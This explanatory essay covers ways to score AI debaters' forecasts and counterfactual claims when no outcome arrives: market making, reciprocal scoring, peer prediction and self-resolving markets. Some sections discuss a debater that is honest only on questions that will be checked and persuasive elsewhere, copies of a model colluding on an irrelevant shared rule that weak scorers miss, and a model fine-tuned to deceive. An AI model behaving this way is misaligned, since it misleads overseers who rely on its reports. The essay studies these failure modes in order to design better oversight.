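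FutureSim is harder because the agents had to come up with the possible answers themselves. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, put the right answer first on 25% of the questions. Goel and colleagues also scored the probabilities on a scale where 1 means certain and right, 0 means declining to answer, and −1 means certain and wrong. The open-weight models scored below zero in their standard setups, so they would have done better by making no forecasts. In a setup built for the task, with extra prompts and a structured memory, the agents all scored above zero. A model's track record in one setup therefore may not carry over when developers put the model into a debate.

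GPT-5.5 was also overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its final answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%, and in 9% it had given at least 75%. Models sometimes treated their own earlier notes from the simulation as established facts, which led to more confident mistakes. But GPT-5.5 sometimes moved towards the right answer before the betting site Polymarket did, including on the Super Bowl.

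A forecaster with a worse record can still improve a combined forecast. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four open-weight models, without web search, on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. But combining model forecasts with the existing ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, gave a score 3.4% better than the existing forecasts alone. The models helped more where a market or crowd had few participants.

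A judge who always sided with the debater with the better record would lose the benefit of combining the two debaters' forecasts. The judge should also collect both forecasts before the debaters see each other's, because when Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first, the measured value of combining the two fell by about half.

### Records made after the fact

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers usually back-test models. They ask a model about events that have already happened, while trying to limit it to information from before the event. If later information leaks in, the debater's record can look better than it could have been at the time.

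Some questions reveal their answers by being in the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 test of resolved questions. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset revealed their answers this way, and at least 10% in another. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

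Questions generated from news articles have a different problem. They can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in advance, so a forecaster could guess that the answer was yes. Even weak classifiers could use such clues to answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

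Search engines also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked only for pages from before December 2018, a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, perhaps because the search engine ranks old pages using newer data. A page with an old date may also contain newer text. To avoid this, Chandak and colleagues took their articles from monthly archives that nobody updates, and gave their model only articles published at least a month before a question resolved. They also removed clues to the answers from their training questions. When they skipped this step, training made the model worse at forecasting.

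A model's official knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly ends, isn't reliable either. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave 15 November as the date Presidents Biden and Xi met. They concede that the answer might have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a November meeting.

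A model may also find human forecasts for the same question online and copy them. It would then appear to match the crowd without any forecasting ability of its own. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

Leakage doesn't always make a large difference. Lu collected the news for 130 of her questions on the day each one opened, so no later information could get in. The models did about as well on these as on the 334 questions whose news she collected afterwards. Paleka and colleagues say they haven't proved that any published result is inflated, only that the tests can't rule it out.

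### Accurate wherever anyone checks

Even if Alice's record is large, recent and free of leaks, she could answer the treaty question differently from the questions in that record, because she knows that nobody will check her answer in time. She might forecast honestly whenever a question resolves within two years, and otherwise say whatever wins the debate.

An honest Alice and a strategic one would give the same probabilities on every question that has resolved, so each outcome multiplies the odds between them by exactly 1. The judge therefore knows no more about which Alice is in the debate after 960 questions than at the start, and a longer record would not help. A good record is evidence that Alice can forecast questions like those in it, but not that she is using this ability on the treaty.

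Alice doesn't have to plan any of this. If developers train her on outcomes where they have them and on the judge's verdict where they don't, she could learn to be accurate on the questions that resolve and persuasive on the rest. Developers who looked only at her record would see her forecasts getting better.

As a precaution, the overseers can collect all of Alice's answers first and then pay to investigate some at random, so that she doesn't know in advance which ones will be checked. This can work for claims that are expensive but not impossible to check, such as how a programme affected people who are hard to trace. It doesn't work for the treaty, because the question has to mention 2060, so Alice can tell that nobody will be able to check her answer soon.

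Developers could also try to test Alice on a long-range question that has already resolved. They would need a model that had learned nothing from the last few decades, or she would remember the answer. Even a model like that might work out that someone is testing it and behave honestly only for the test.

Bob can look for claims about the near future that follow from Alice's forecast. If the treaty's risk is only 1% a year, there are probably few signs of trouble today, and she should expect few in the next two years. He can ask her to forecast whether either government will miss an inspection or cut the treaty's budget by 2028. Her record will suffer if she distorts these answers to fit her forecast for 2060, and if her honest answers imply a higher risk, Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

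But Alice may say that the treaty is safe for now and that whether it survives after 2040 depends on a technology nobody has built. Then her near-term forecasts can all be honest and accurate, whatever she says about 2060.

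## Can probabilities be scored when no outcome ever arrives?

No outcome will arrive in time to score the 30% probability Alice gave the treaty, so the score has to be based on something else. Every substitute researchers have proposed is the opinion of either the judge or another forecaster.

### The judge's final probability

The simplest substitute is the judge's final probability, which rewarded debaters for copying the judge's error in the example of the bridge that nobody inspects. If Alice reports $q$ and the judge ends at $r$, the logarithmic rule, written here as a reward so that higher is better, gives her

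$$r\ln q + (1-r)\ln(1-q).$$

Alice has to report before she knows $r$, the judge's final probability. Because the formula is linear in $r$, her best report is the average value she expects $r$ to take. Suppose she thinks the evidence supports 30%, but Bob has a vivid story about a collapse. She thinks there is an even chance that the story will persuade the judge, who would then end at 60% instead of 30%. Her best report is 45%.

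Alice's best report is her true belief only if she expects the debate to bring the judge to that belief. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proves that she would expect this of an ideal listener, who is perfectly rational, shares her prior beliefs and accepts her honest report. The listener may learn other things later, but on average Alice expects their final probability to match hers. The proof doesn't cover a judge who overreacts to vivid stories.

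Alice can also influence $r$. If she and the judge agree on 30%, she scores −0.61, but if they agree on 1%, she scores −0.06, so she gains by persuading the judge to be more certain. Rewarding her only for beating Bob doesn't remove this incentive. If she says 30% and he says 50%, her lead is 0.08 when the judge ends at 30% and 0.34 when the judge ends at zero. As with rewards based on the judge's confidence, only Bob's arguments counteract the incentive.

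### Predicting where the arguments will lead

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two debaters with a predictor and an adversary:

1. The predictor states the probability that it expects the judge to hold at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The predictor sees the argument and predicts again. The two repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.
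4. The developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker who sets a price, and the adversary to a trader who can change the odds of the event. If a "yes" share costs 30 cents and the trader has an argument that will move the judge to 45%, each dollar spent on shares becomes worth $1.50. The price is stable only when no remaining argument would move the judge away from it. The predictor should therefore learn to state from the start what the judge would think after hearing every argument. In a debate, by contrast, the judge hears only the best arguments for two positions.

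This method works without outcomes, but the final price is still only an opinion. Hubinger concedes that a judge may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, even after hearing the replies. He hopes cross-examining the adversary would help.

Commenters on the post raised other problems. A stable price may not exist, because the adversary may find something to say that shifts the judge away from any answer, including the right one. An argument could also make a prediction perfectly stable by stopping the judge from reading the replies. In one commenter's example, the predictor does this by telling the judge to run out of the room.

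Another objection is that the judge here has to reach the answer personally, while a judge in a debate only has to decide one disputed step. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time. A debate can settle the sum of a long list by halving it, as with the count of primes, but here the adversary would have to walk the judge through the whole list. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers for the two halves. The commenter answered that such citations could be circular, with the false claims "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8" each supporting the other.

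The adversary must also optimize only for its next argument. If it plans ahead, it gets more reward by releasing its evidence in small pieces that each move the judge a little. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage because he thinks it is easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans.

A commenter raised the hardest case for unresolved claims by imagining asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries without settling it. The commenter asked what the predictor would output if the judge's opinion on a question would take far longer to settle than on any question used in training. Hubinger answered that this depends on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows.

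There is little evidence about market making as a method. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes showed that open-weight language models can play the roles, but did not implement the training steps or measure whether the method works. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) presents market making as a way to coordinate several language models, which trade on a claim until its price reflects their collective belief.

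### Predicting another team's median

Karger and colleagues score forecasts against other forecasters' predictions instead of the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit people with strong track records and divide them into teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and earns more the closer they get. Since everyone expects the other team to be careful and well informed, their best guess at its median should be their own best guess at the truth.

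Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could also all guess lazily. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one participant always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same number.

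In June 2021 they tested the idea on ten questions that resolved within four weeks, about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, and 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error on two standardised measures, where more negative means more accurate.

| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error across five percentiles |
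|---|---|---|---|
| Told that nobody would score them | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The people paid for matching the superforecasters did as well on the main measure as those paid for matching the outcome, and slightly worse on the other measure. But this experiment scored people against a panel of known experts, not against each other, so it didn't test whether two ordinary groups would settle on a low-effort answer.

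In the other study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters did predict each other's medians. In August 2020 they estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 that year.

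The agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The forecasters' median forecast for total deaths in 2020, assuming no new policy, was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Later studies supported some of their ranking, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings. But several found little evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, though the teams had rated them the most effective single policy. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

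Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using information that only they have. If Alice has read a report that nobody on the other team will find, her best strategy is to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for questions about long-range scenarios and about which measures would reduce the risk most.

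### Paying for surprising agreement

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead handles private information by rewarding Alice if her report makes someone else's report easier to predict.

Suppose one treaty in five is fragile. An inspector finds a warning sign in 60% of fragile treaties and 10% of sound ones, and Alice and Bob inspect separately. Each finds a warning 20% of the time. If Alice finds one, the chance that Bob does too is 40%, and if she doesn't, it is 15%. A payment for simple agreement would make her hide a warning, because Bob has probably not found one. Peer prediction instead pays her

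$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Bob's report} \mid \text{Alice's report})}{P(\text{Bob's report})}.$$

| Alice reports | Bob reports a warning | Bob reports no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | $\ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69$ | $\ln(0.60/0.80) = -0.29$ |
| No warning | $\ln(0.15/0.20) = -0.29$ | $\ln(0.85/0.80) = 0.06$ |

If Bob is honest and Alice has found a warning, her expected score is 0.10 for reporting it and −0.08 for hiding it. If she has found nothing, her expected score is 0.01 for saying so and −0.14 for a false alarm.

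The organisers need to know all these probabilities. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes this requirement by asking everyone two questions, what they think and how they expect others to answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of inspectors report a warning when the typical prediction was 20%, each inspector who reported one earns $\ln(0.30/0.20) \approx 0.41$ points. A separate score rewards people for predicting the others' answers well.

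In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use a small language model to supply the probabilities. It estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The increase in log probability is the score for the answer it saw. They used these scores to rank about 120,000 pairs of answers, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned to deceive to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The training recovered most of the truthfulness the larger model had lost, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters.

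Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with asking a model to judge answers directly. The direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times larger, and it resisted deception better as the size gap grew. Measuring this required questions with known answers, so the results don't show how well peer prediction would work on the treaty.

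The basic theorem assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic and prove that a large and varied pool of models can replace the assumption, but the pool may have to be very large. For example, their formula gives about 1,470 participants and as many scoring models if both of their measures of how much beliefs vary are 1, there are four possible answers, and nobody should gain more than 0.1 by lying (with 95% probability). Their training experiment had four participants. The formula's number is sufficient but may not be necessary, and far fewer may do in practice.

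### Letting the last forecaster stand in for the outcome

Srinivasan and colleagues use a forecaster who knows more than the others as the substitute for the outcome. Their self-resolving prediction market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier reports, adds some evidence of their own and states a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
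3. The last report, $r$, takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the probability from $q'$ to $q$ earns
$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'}.$$
4. The last $k$ forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

If Alice moves the treaty's probability from 30% to 40%, she earns 0.07 if the final report is 50% and loses 0.07 if it is 20%. A forecaster who repeats the previous number earns nothing, so nobody earns anything when everyone reports the same number.

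The gap of $k$ forecasters stops Alice from profiting by misleading the last one, because enough later evidence outweighs whatever she says. With warning signs like the inspectors', Srinivasan and colleagues' proven bound requires 33 further pieces of independent evidence. Alice should then expect the last report to be within one percentage point of her own belief.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of a market with no eventual outcome, calling it "a bubble without a fundamental value" because the price depends only on later prices. It also discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The replications took much longer than expected, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had thought they were betting on real results, so this doesn't show that a market works when everyone knows no results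 will come.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each forecaster's best choice if all the others are honest. They acknowledge that other equilibria exist, such as one in which everyone swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no", but consider them less plausible. They leave experiments to future work and say that tests of related methods have had mixed results.

### When the debaters are copies

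Two copies of one model may share mistakes that comparing their track records won't reveal. They may also settle on an uninformative answer that these scoring methods reward both of them for giving.

Inspectors can easily coordinate to exploit their payment table. If Alice and Bob always report a warning, each earns 0.69 per treaty, while honest inspectors average 0.03. Organisers can prevent this by estimating the probabilities from the reports themselves. Then, if Bob always reports a warning, Alice's report doesn't make his easier to predict, so she earns $\ln(1/1) = 0$.

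It is harder to stop the copies from using a shared but irrelevant rule. Suppose both report a warning whenever the treaty was signed in a year divisible by five, which happens a fifth of the time. They always agree, so the original table gives them an average reward of 0.19, and the corrected probabilities would give them 0.50. An organiser who knew the rule could predict both reports and would give them no reward. A scoring model much weaker than the copies might never detect the rule.

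Karger and colleagues recommend anonymous teams, monitoring, and more than two teams to prevent collusion. These measures mainly stop friends from sharing answers, but copies of the same model can follow the same rule without communicating. The table lists what each method needs from its participants.

| Method | What replaces the outcome | What has to be independent |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring against the judge | The judge's final probability | The judge's knowledge, if both debaters share an error |
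| Market making | The judge's opinion after all arguments | The adversary's ability to see what the predictor missed |
| Reciprocal scoring | The other team's median | The teams' errors |
| Peer prediction | Another participant's report | Prior beliefs, which must either be the same for everyone or vary independently |
| Self-resolving market | The last report | Each forecaster's evidence, given the true answer |

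Copies of a model satisfy peer prediction's assumption of shared beliefs better than people do. But the theorem only establishes that participants do best by reporting what they believe. If both copies believe that the treaty is safe because they misread the same clause, their honest reports will agree and be wrong. The experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that peers can expose a model trained to lie, which is a different problem from a mistake shared by all the participants.

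Copies break the self-resolving market more directly. If 33 copies have read the same documents, together they add only one piece of evidence, and the last copy has no more information than the first. If later copies simply follow earlier ones, a copy that moves the probability from 30% to 99% scores 1.14, while one that moves it to 40%, the level the evidence supports, scores 0.02. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the organisers could place $k$ trusted forecasters at the end, if they have them.

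Giving each copy different documents would restore some independence. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) tested identical models with different private information, and the models learned when to bet heavily and when to hold back. But the method settles bets only after the outcome is revealed. Different documents also can't correct a fault in how every copy reads them.

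These methods also create a problem for debate. If Alice and Bob are each other's reference, both score higher when they agree, so Bob loses his reason to look for flaws in her argument. The overseers could instead score both debaters against a panel that takes no part in the debate, and reward each debater only for outscoring the other. The panel would need to make different mistakes from the debaters, so it should include models from other developers or people with good track records. But models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, so they may still share the mistake about the treaty.

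## Can a claim about what would have happened be refuted?

The treaty question will resolve in 2060, too late to score Alice. A claim about what would have happened, such as how many lives a mask mandate would have saved in 2020, never resolves, because history takes only one course. Courts still have to decide whether a patient would have recovered with better care, and inquiries still have to decide whether different rules would have prevented a disaster.

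Alice can refute Bob's claim about what would have happened only if it conflicts with something she can show the judge. Whether it conflicts depends partly on what the word "would" commits Bob to.

### What "would" commits a debater to

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known accounts of counterfactuals around 1970. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives the rough idea in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, which is that "if A were true, C would be true" is true exactly when, among the possible worlds where A is true, C is true in those most similar to ours. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone.

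Suppose the council refuses to fund the bridge, and in 2031 Bob says that cars would now be crossing it if the council had funded it. On this account, the judge should imagine a world where one or two councillors changed their votes and steel cost what it actually cost. A world where the town also struck oil is too different from the actual one to matter.

Stalnaker's theory picks out a single nearest possible world, while Lewis allows several to be equally near and requires the consequent to be true in all of them. So if a fair coin was never tossed, Lewis counts both "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" as false. Stalnaker imagines two people arguing over heads or tails after a thief has taken the coin. If the thief took it after the toss but before anyone looked, one of them is right, though they will never know which. If the thief took it before the toss, Stalnaker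 says that neither is right unless some further fact settles it.

Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, goes further and argues that any chance of a different result makes a "would" claim false, however small the chance. His argument uses a coin that has one chance in a million of landing tails:

1. Assume that whatever is extremely likely to happen *would* happen.
2. Then if someone tossed the coin 100 million times, the first toss would land heads, and so would the second, and so on. All of them would land heads.
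3. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. By the same assumption, they would not all land heads.
4. The assumption leads to a contradiction, so it is false.

Setting a higher threshold for "extremely likely" doesn't help, because Hájek can always choose a more biased coin and toss it more times. Physics suggests that almost everything involves a little chance, so he concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, including "If I were to jump, I would come down". He thinks they can still be reasonable to assert, and that we mistake this for their being true.

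Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, avoids this conclusion by proposing that there are basic facts about what would have happened. Such a fact could make "the coin would have landed heads" true even though nobody could observe that fact.

These views have very different consequences for a debater told to be honest. If Hájek is right, an honest Alice can hardly ever say "would", and Bob can refute any counterfactual by naming a remote chance that things would have gone otherwise. Such a refutation is as useless to the judge as "nobody can know". If Lewis is right, Bob can refute Alice only by finding a world just as near as hers in which her claim fails. If Stefánsson is right, Alice's claim could be false even though neither debater could find anything wrong with it.

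Alice can avoid the dispute by stating a probability. Hájek says there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, but he accepts that its chance of heads would have been one half. Hájek (2014) also describes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's view that our confidence in any conditional "if A, then C" is the probability of C on the supposition that A.

Debaters need to be careful about what a counterfactual supposes. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is almost certain, because Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is much more doubtful. To assess the second claim, a debater has to start from the situation before the shooting and ignore what happened afterwards. Bob could make a weak counterfactual look strong by relying on facts that the change would have altered.

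### One patient and the average patient

Statisticians describe counterfactuals using potential outcomes. For each patient, let $Y_1$ be 1 if the patient would recover with a treatment and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_0$ be 1 if they would recover without it and 0 otherwise. The effect of the treatment on that patient is $Y_1 - Y_0$. A doctor who treats the patient observes $Y_1$ but never learns $Y_0$.

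Researchers can still measure the average effect, $E[Y_1] - E[Y_0]$. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the untreated patients show how the treated ones would have done on average without it. If 70% of the treated and 50% of the untreated recover, the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. A large enough trial can therefore refute a debater who claims 40 points. A doctor who knows nothing else about the next patient needs only this average to decide whether to treat them.

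A question about one past case is harder. Suppose a patient in the trial took the treatment and recovered. Would they have recovered anyway? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability that they would not have recovered the probability of necessity:

$$PN = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid \text{treated, recovered}).$$

They prove that when chance decides who gets the treatment, the data restrict this probability to a range. Write $p_1$ for the recovery rate of the treated and $p_0$ for that of the untreated:

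$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

Here the lower end is $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$ and the upper end is $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$.

If Bob says 0.9, Alice can refute him with the trial. His answer means that 90% of the 70% who recovered with the treatment needed it, which is 63% of all patients. None of those patients would recover untreated. But 50% of patients do recover untreated, and the two groups add up to 113% of patients, when they can't exceed 100%. With 200 patients in each arm of the trial, the excess of 13 points is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

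Suppose instead that Alice says 0.35 and Bob says 0.65. The table shows what each answer implies about the patients, along with the two ends of the range.

| Probability of necessity | Recover either way | Recover only if treated | Recover only if untreated | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.35 (Alice) | 45.5% | 24.5% | 4.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.65 (Bob) | 24.5% | 45.5% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
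| 0.71 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% |

In every row, 70% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients recover. Repeating the trial a thousand times would measure those two rates more precisely but wouldn't favour Alice over Bob. Tian and Pearl prove that the range is sharp, meaning nobody can narrow it without further data or assumptions. If the judge has only such trials, the best-supported answer is the whole range.

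### What could separate 0.35 from 0.65

If Bob is right, the treatment stops about a quarter of patients from recovering, so Alice can ask him how it harms them and whether doctors have seen any sign of this. If the debaters agree that the treatment never prevents a recovery, an assumption known as monotonicity, the probability is exactly 0.29 and Alice's 0.35 is also wrong. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) gets exact values from either monotonicity or a conditional independence assumption, and warns that both may fail in practice. If, for example, whether a patient would recover with the treatment were unrelated to whether they would recover without it, the probability would be 0.5.

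Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower ranges by also using other measurements of the same patients. As an invented example, suppose half the patients carry a blood marker. Among them, 90% recover with the treatment and 20% without it. Among the rest, 50% recover with it and 80% without it. Overall, 70% still recover with the treatment and 50% without it. But at least 70% of the carriers recover only because of the treatment, which is 35% of all patients, so the probability of necessity is at least $0.35/0.70 = 0.5$. This refutes Alice's 0.35. Monotonicity is also refuted, because the treatment harms some patients without the marker.

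Tian and Pearl also show that combining a trial with records of ordinary practice can reveal more than either does alone. Suppose the trial's patients are typical. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the treatment, and 90% of them recover, compared with 50% of those who decline it. The trial shows that 50% of all patients would recover untreated. Since those who decline the treatment recover at that same rate, those who choose it must also have had a 50% chance of recovering without it. Applying the formula to 90% and 50% gives a range of 0.44 to 0.56 for a patient who chose the treatment and recovered, so Alice and Bob are both wrong about such a patient.

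Researchers can also tighten the range by using partial knowledge of which variables affect which others, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does. In a debate, Bob would have to defend that knowledge too.

Courts face the same question when someone who fell ill after exposure to a chemical sues the manufacturer. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held the defendant responsible only if the exposure more than doubles the risk. If nothing else explains the difference in risk, meeting this threshold guarantees that the probability of necessity, the chance that the claimant would have stayed well without the exposure, is above one half. If 70% of exposed people and 50% of unexposed people fell ill, the risk would be only 1.4 times as high and the claimant would lose, although up to 71% of the exposed people who fell ill might have stayed well without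 the exposure.

For the mask mandate, the "patient" is the whole country. If hundreds of towns had drawn lots to decide which would have a mandate, the results would show the average effect on a town. They wouldn't settle how many people a national mandate would have saved in 2020, because people travel between towns and a national order might have changed behaviour in ways a local one doesn't.

### Six tests for an alternative history

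Historians rarely have a trial to test their counterfactuals. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for judging them. Suppose Bob claims that a federal mask mandate in spring 2020 would have saved 50,000 American lives that year. Alice could apply each criterion as follows.

1. **Clarity.** Bob has to specify what changes and what follows from it. Alice asks when the mandate starts, where it applies, what the penalty is, and whether the 50,000 includes deaths from causes other than COVID-19. If Bob's evidence comes from places that fined people and he is imagining a mandate with no fines, his number has no support.
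2. **Logical consistency.** The steps in his argument must be compatible with each other and with the change. Bob may assume that everyone could get a good mask, but a mandate would have increased demand at a time when hospitals were already running short.
3. **Minimal rewriting of history.** He should alter as few established facts as possible. If his 50,000 also requires every governor to enforce the mandate and most of the public to welcome it, Alice can say that he has changed three things and credited the mandate with the effects of all of them.
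4. **Consistency with theory.** His argument has to fit what scientists know about how the virus spreads. If most infections happened at home, where the mandate wouldn't apply, she can ask how it prevented so many.
5. **Consistency with statistics.** The effect he needs should be about the size that studies have found. Alice can work backwards from 50,000 to the fall in transmission it implies, then compare that with the falls researchers measured in places that had mandates.
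6. **Projectability.** The links in his argument should have consequences that someone can test elsewhere. If mandates save lives in the way Bob describes, deaths should have risen in states that dropped theirs early, compared with similar states that kept them.

The first criterion doesn't require any knowledge of epidemics, so the judge can apply it even if Alice does badly. The last criterion is the most useful to her, because it turns a claim about a world that never existed into claims about real places. Bob can reply that those places differ from the country as a whole, and the two then debate whether they do.

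These tests can show that Bob's argument is bad, but they can't determine the right number. Bob could revise his number to 30,000 and pass all six, while Alice could pass with 10,000. The third criterion also has the same problem as the idea of the nearest possible world, because somebody has to decide which of two changes is smaller. Suppose the president orders the mandate after losing an argument with an adviser, or Congress passes it by a few votes. The first changes fewer facts, but the second might produce a mandate that people obey. Some questions, such as how a country would have fared without the pandemic, require a large change anyway.

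Judges may also prefer the version of history that suits their views. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, suggest that people who favour a tough policy towards China have a psychological incentive to believe that toughness would have worked, and that people who favour accommodation have an incentive to believe the opposite. They also argue that some of these disputes hardly matter. They interviewed 15 experts, sorted American opinion into four schools and estimated how each would forecast the future if history had gone differently. The school most worried about China gave a 39% chance that it would lash out militarily within ten years. That estimate fell only to 32% on the assumption that the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to build up its defences.

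Scoblic and colleagues call this a "silver" standard because it measures what people believe about an alternative past, not what would have happened in it. They also assigned the probabilities themselves, based on the experts' statements and writings, so a school's real members might answer differently. A judge could still use the method. If Alice and Bob agree about the future whichever of them is right about the past, the judge may not need to settle that argument.

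### Worlds that can be rerun

Tetlock and Belkin's book included "Rerunning History", a chapter by Lars-Erik Cederman on simulating counterfactuals by computer. IARPA, which had run the forecasting tournaments, later built a research programme around the idea. It invited researchers to a briefing on the programme through its *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017).

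IARPA wanted to learn better lessons from its own failures. Analysts who conclude that they would have avoided a mistake by checking their assumptions twice are making a counterfactual forecast, and nobody had measured how often such forecasts are right. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was therefore little evidence that the usual lessons were the right ones. Because nobody can rerun real history, IARPA tested methods by having hundreds of people forecast outcomes in complex simulations.

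Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, describe one team's work in the programme. Participants learned one of five simulated games, including Stratego and Hanabi, and then worked in teams of three for 12 hours spread over six days. Each team answered 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios, using a set procedure:

1. Study the background material, what happened in the original games, and relevant past cases.
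2. Draw up a causal model with at least five factors, giving the direction and size of each one's effect, and make a first forecast.
3. Discuss disagreements with the team and revise the forecast.

The researchers then compared ways of combining the three members' answers into a team forecast. Including each person's earlier forecasts along with their final one worked best, even though the later forecasts had the benefit of discussion. This improved the team's error score by 0.0066 over an unweighted combination. Giving more weight to members who followed the procedure closely improved it by 0.0052. Giving more weight to members who were accurate about factual outcomes worsened it by 0.0019, and giving more weight to those whose teammates were confident in them worsened it by 0.0034.

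These differences are small, and some may be due to chance, but they are a reason to be careful with track records. A judge who trusts Alice on the mask mandate because she is good at questions about the real world assumes that the same skill works for counterfactuals, and in these games that kind of weighting didn't help.

IARPA credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. Scoblic and colleagues say that research on simulated worlds has reinforced the finding from IARPA's tournaments that the best forecasters' probabilities are surprisingly well calibrated.

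*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested AI forecasters in a similar way, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A forecaster reads a report on a game stopped at turn 60 and predicts what will happen up to 210 turns later. The researchers can copy the saved game, change one thing, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and play on. They then score the forecaster's predictions about the changed game, as if the counterfactual had resolved.

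Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the unchanged games. When the questions used conditional wording but nothing had changed, it scored 0.165, so the wording didn't make its forecasts worse. When the question was about the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. These results cover one model and one change, and Lee, Merrill and Karger describe their intervention tests as demonstrations.

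Forecasting events in their Freeciv game takes some of the same skills as real forecasting. Across 30 models, the ranking on ordinary yes-or-no questions about the game had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking on ForecastBench's real-world questions. This moderate correlation doesn't cover the counterfactual questions, which have no real-world ranking to compare with. Freeciv's computer opponents also follow fixed rules, whereas governments and voters adapt. Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that skill in the game may not carry over to worlds with humanlike adversaries.

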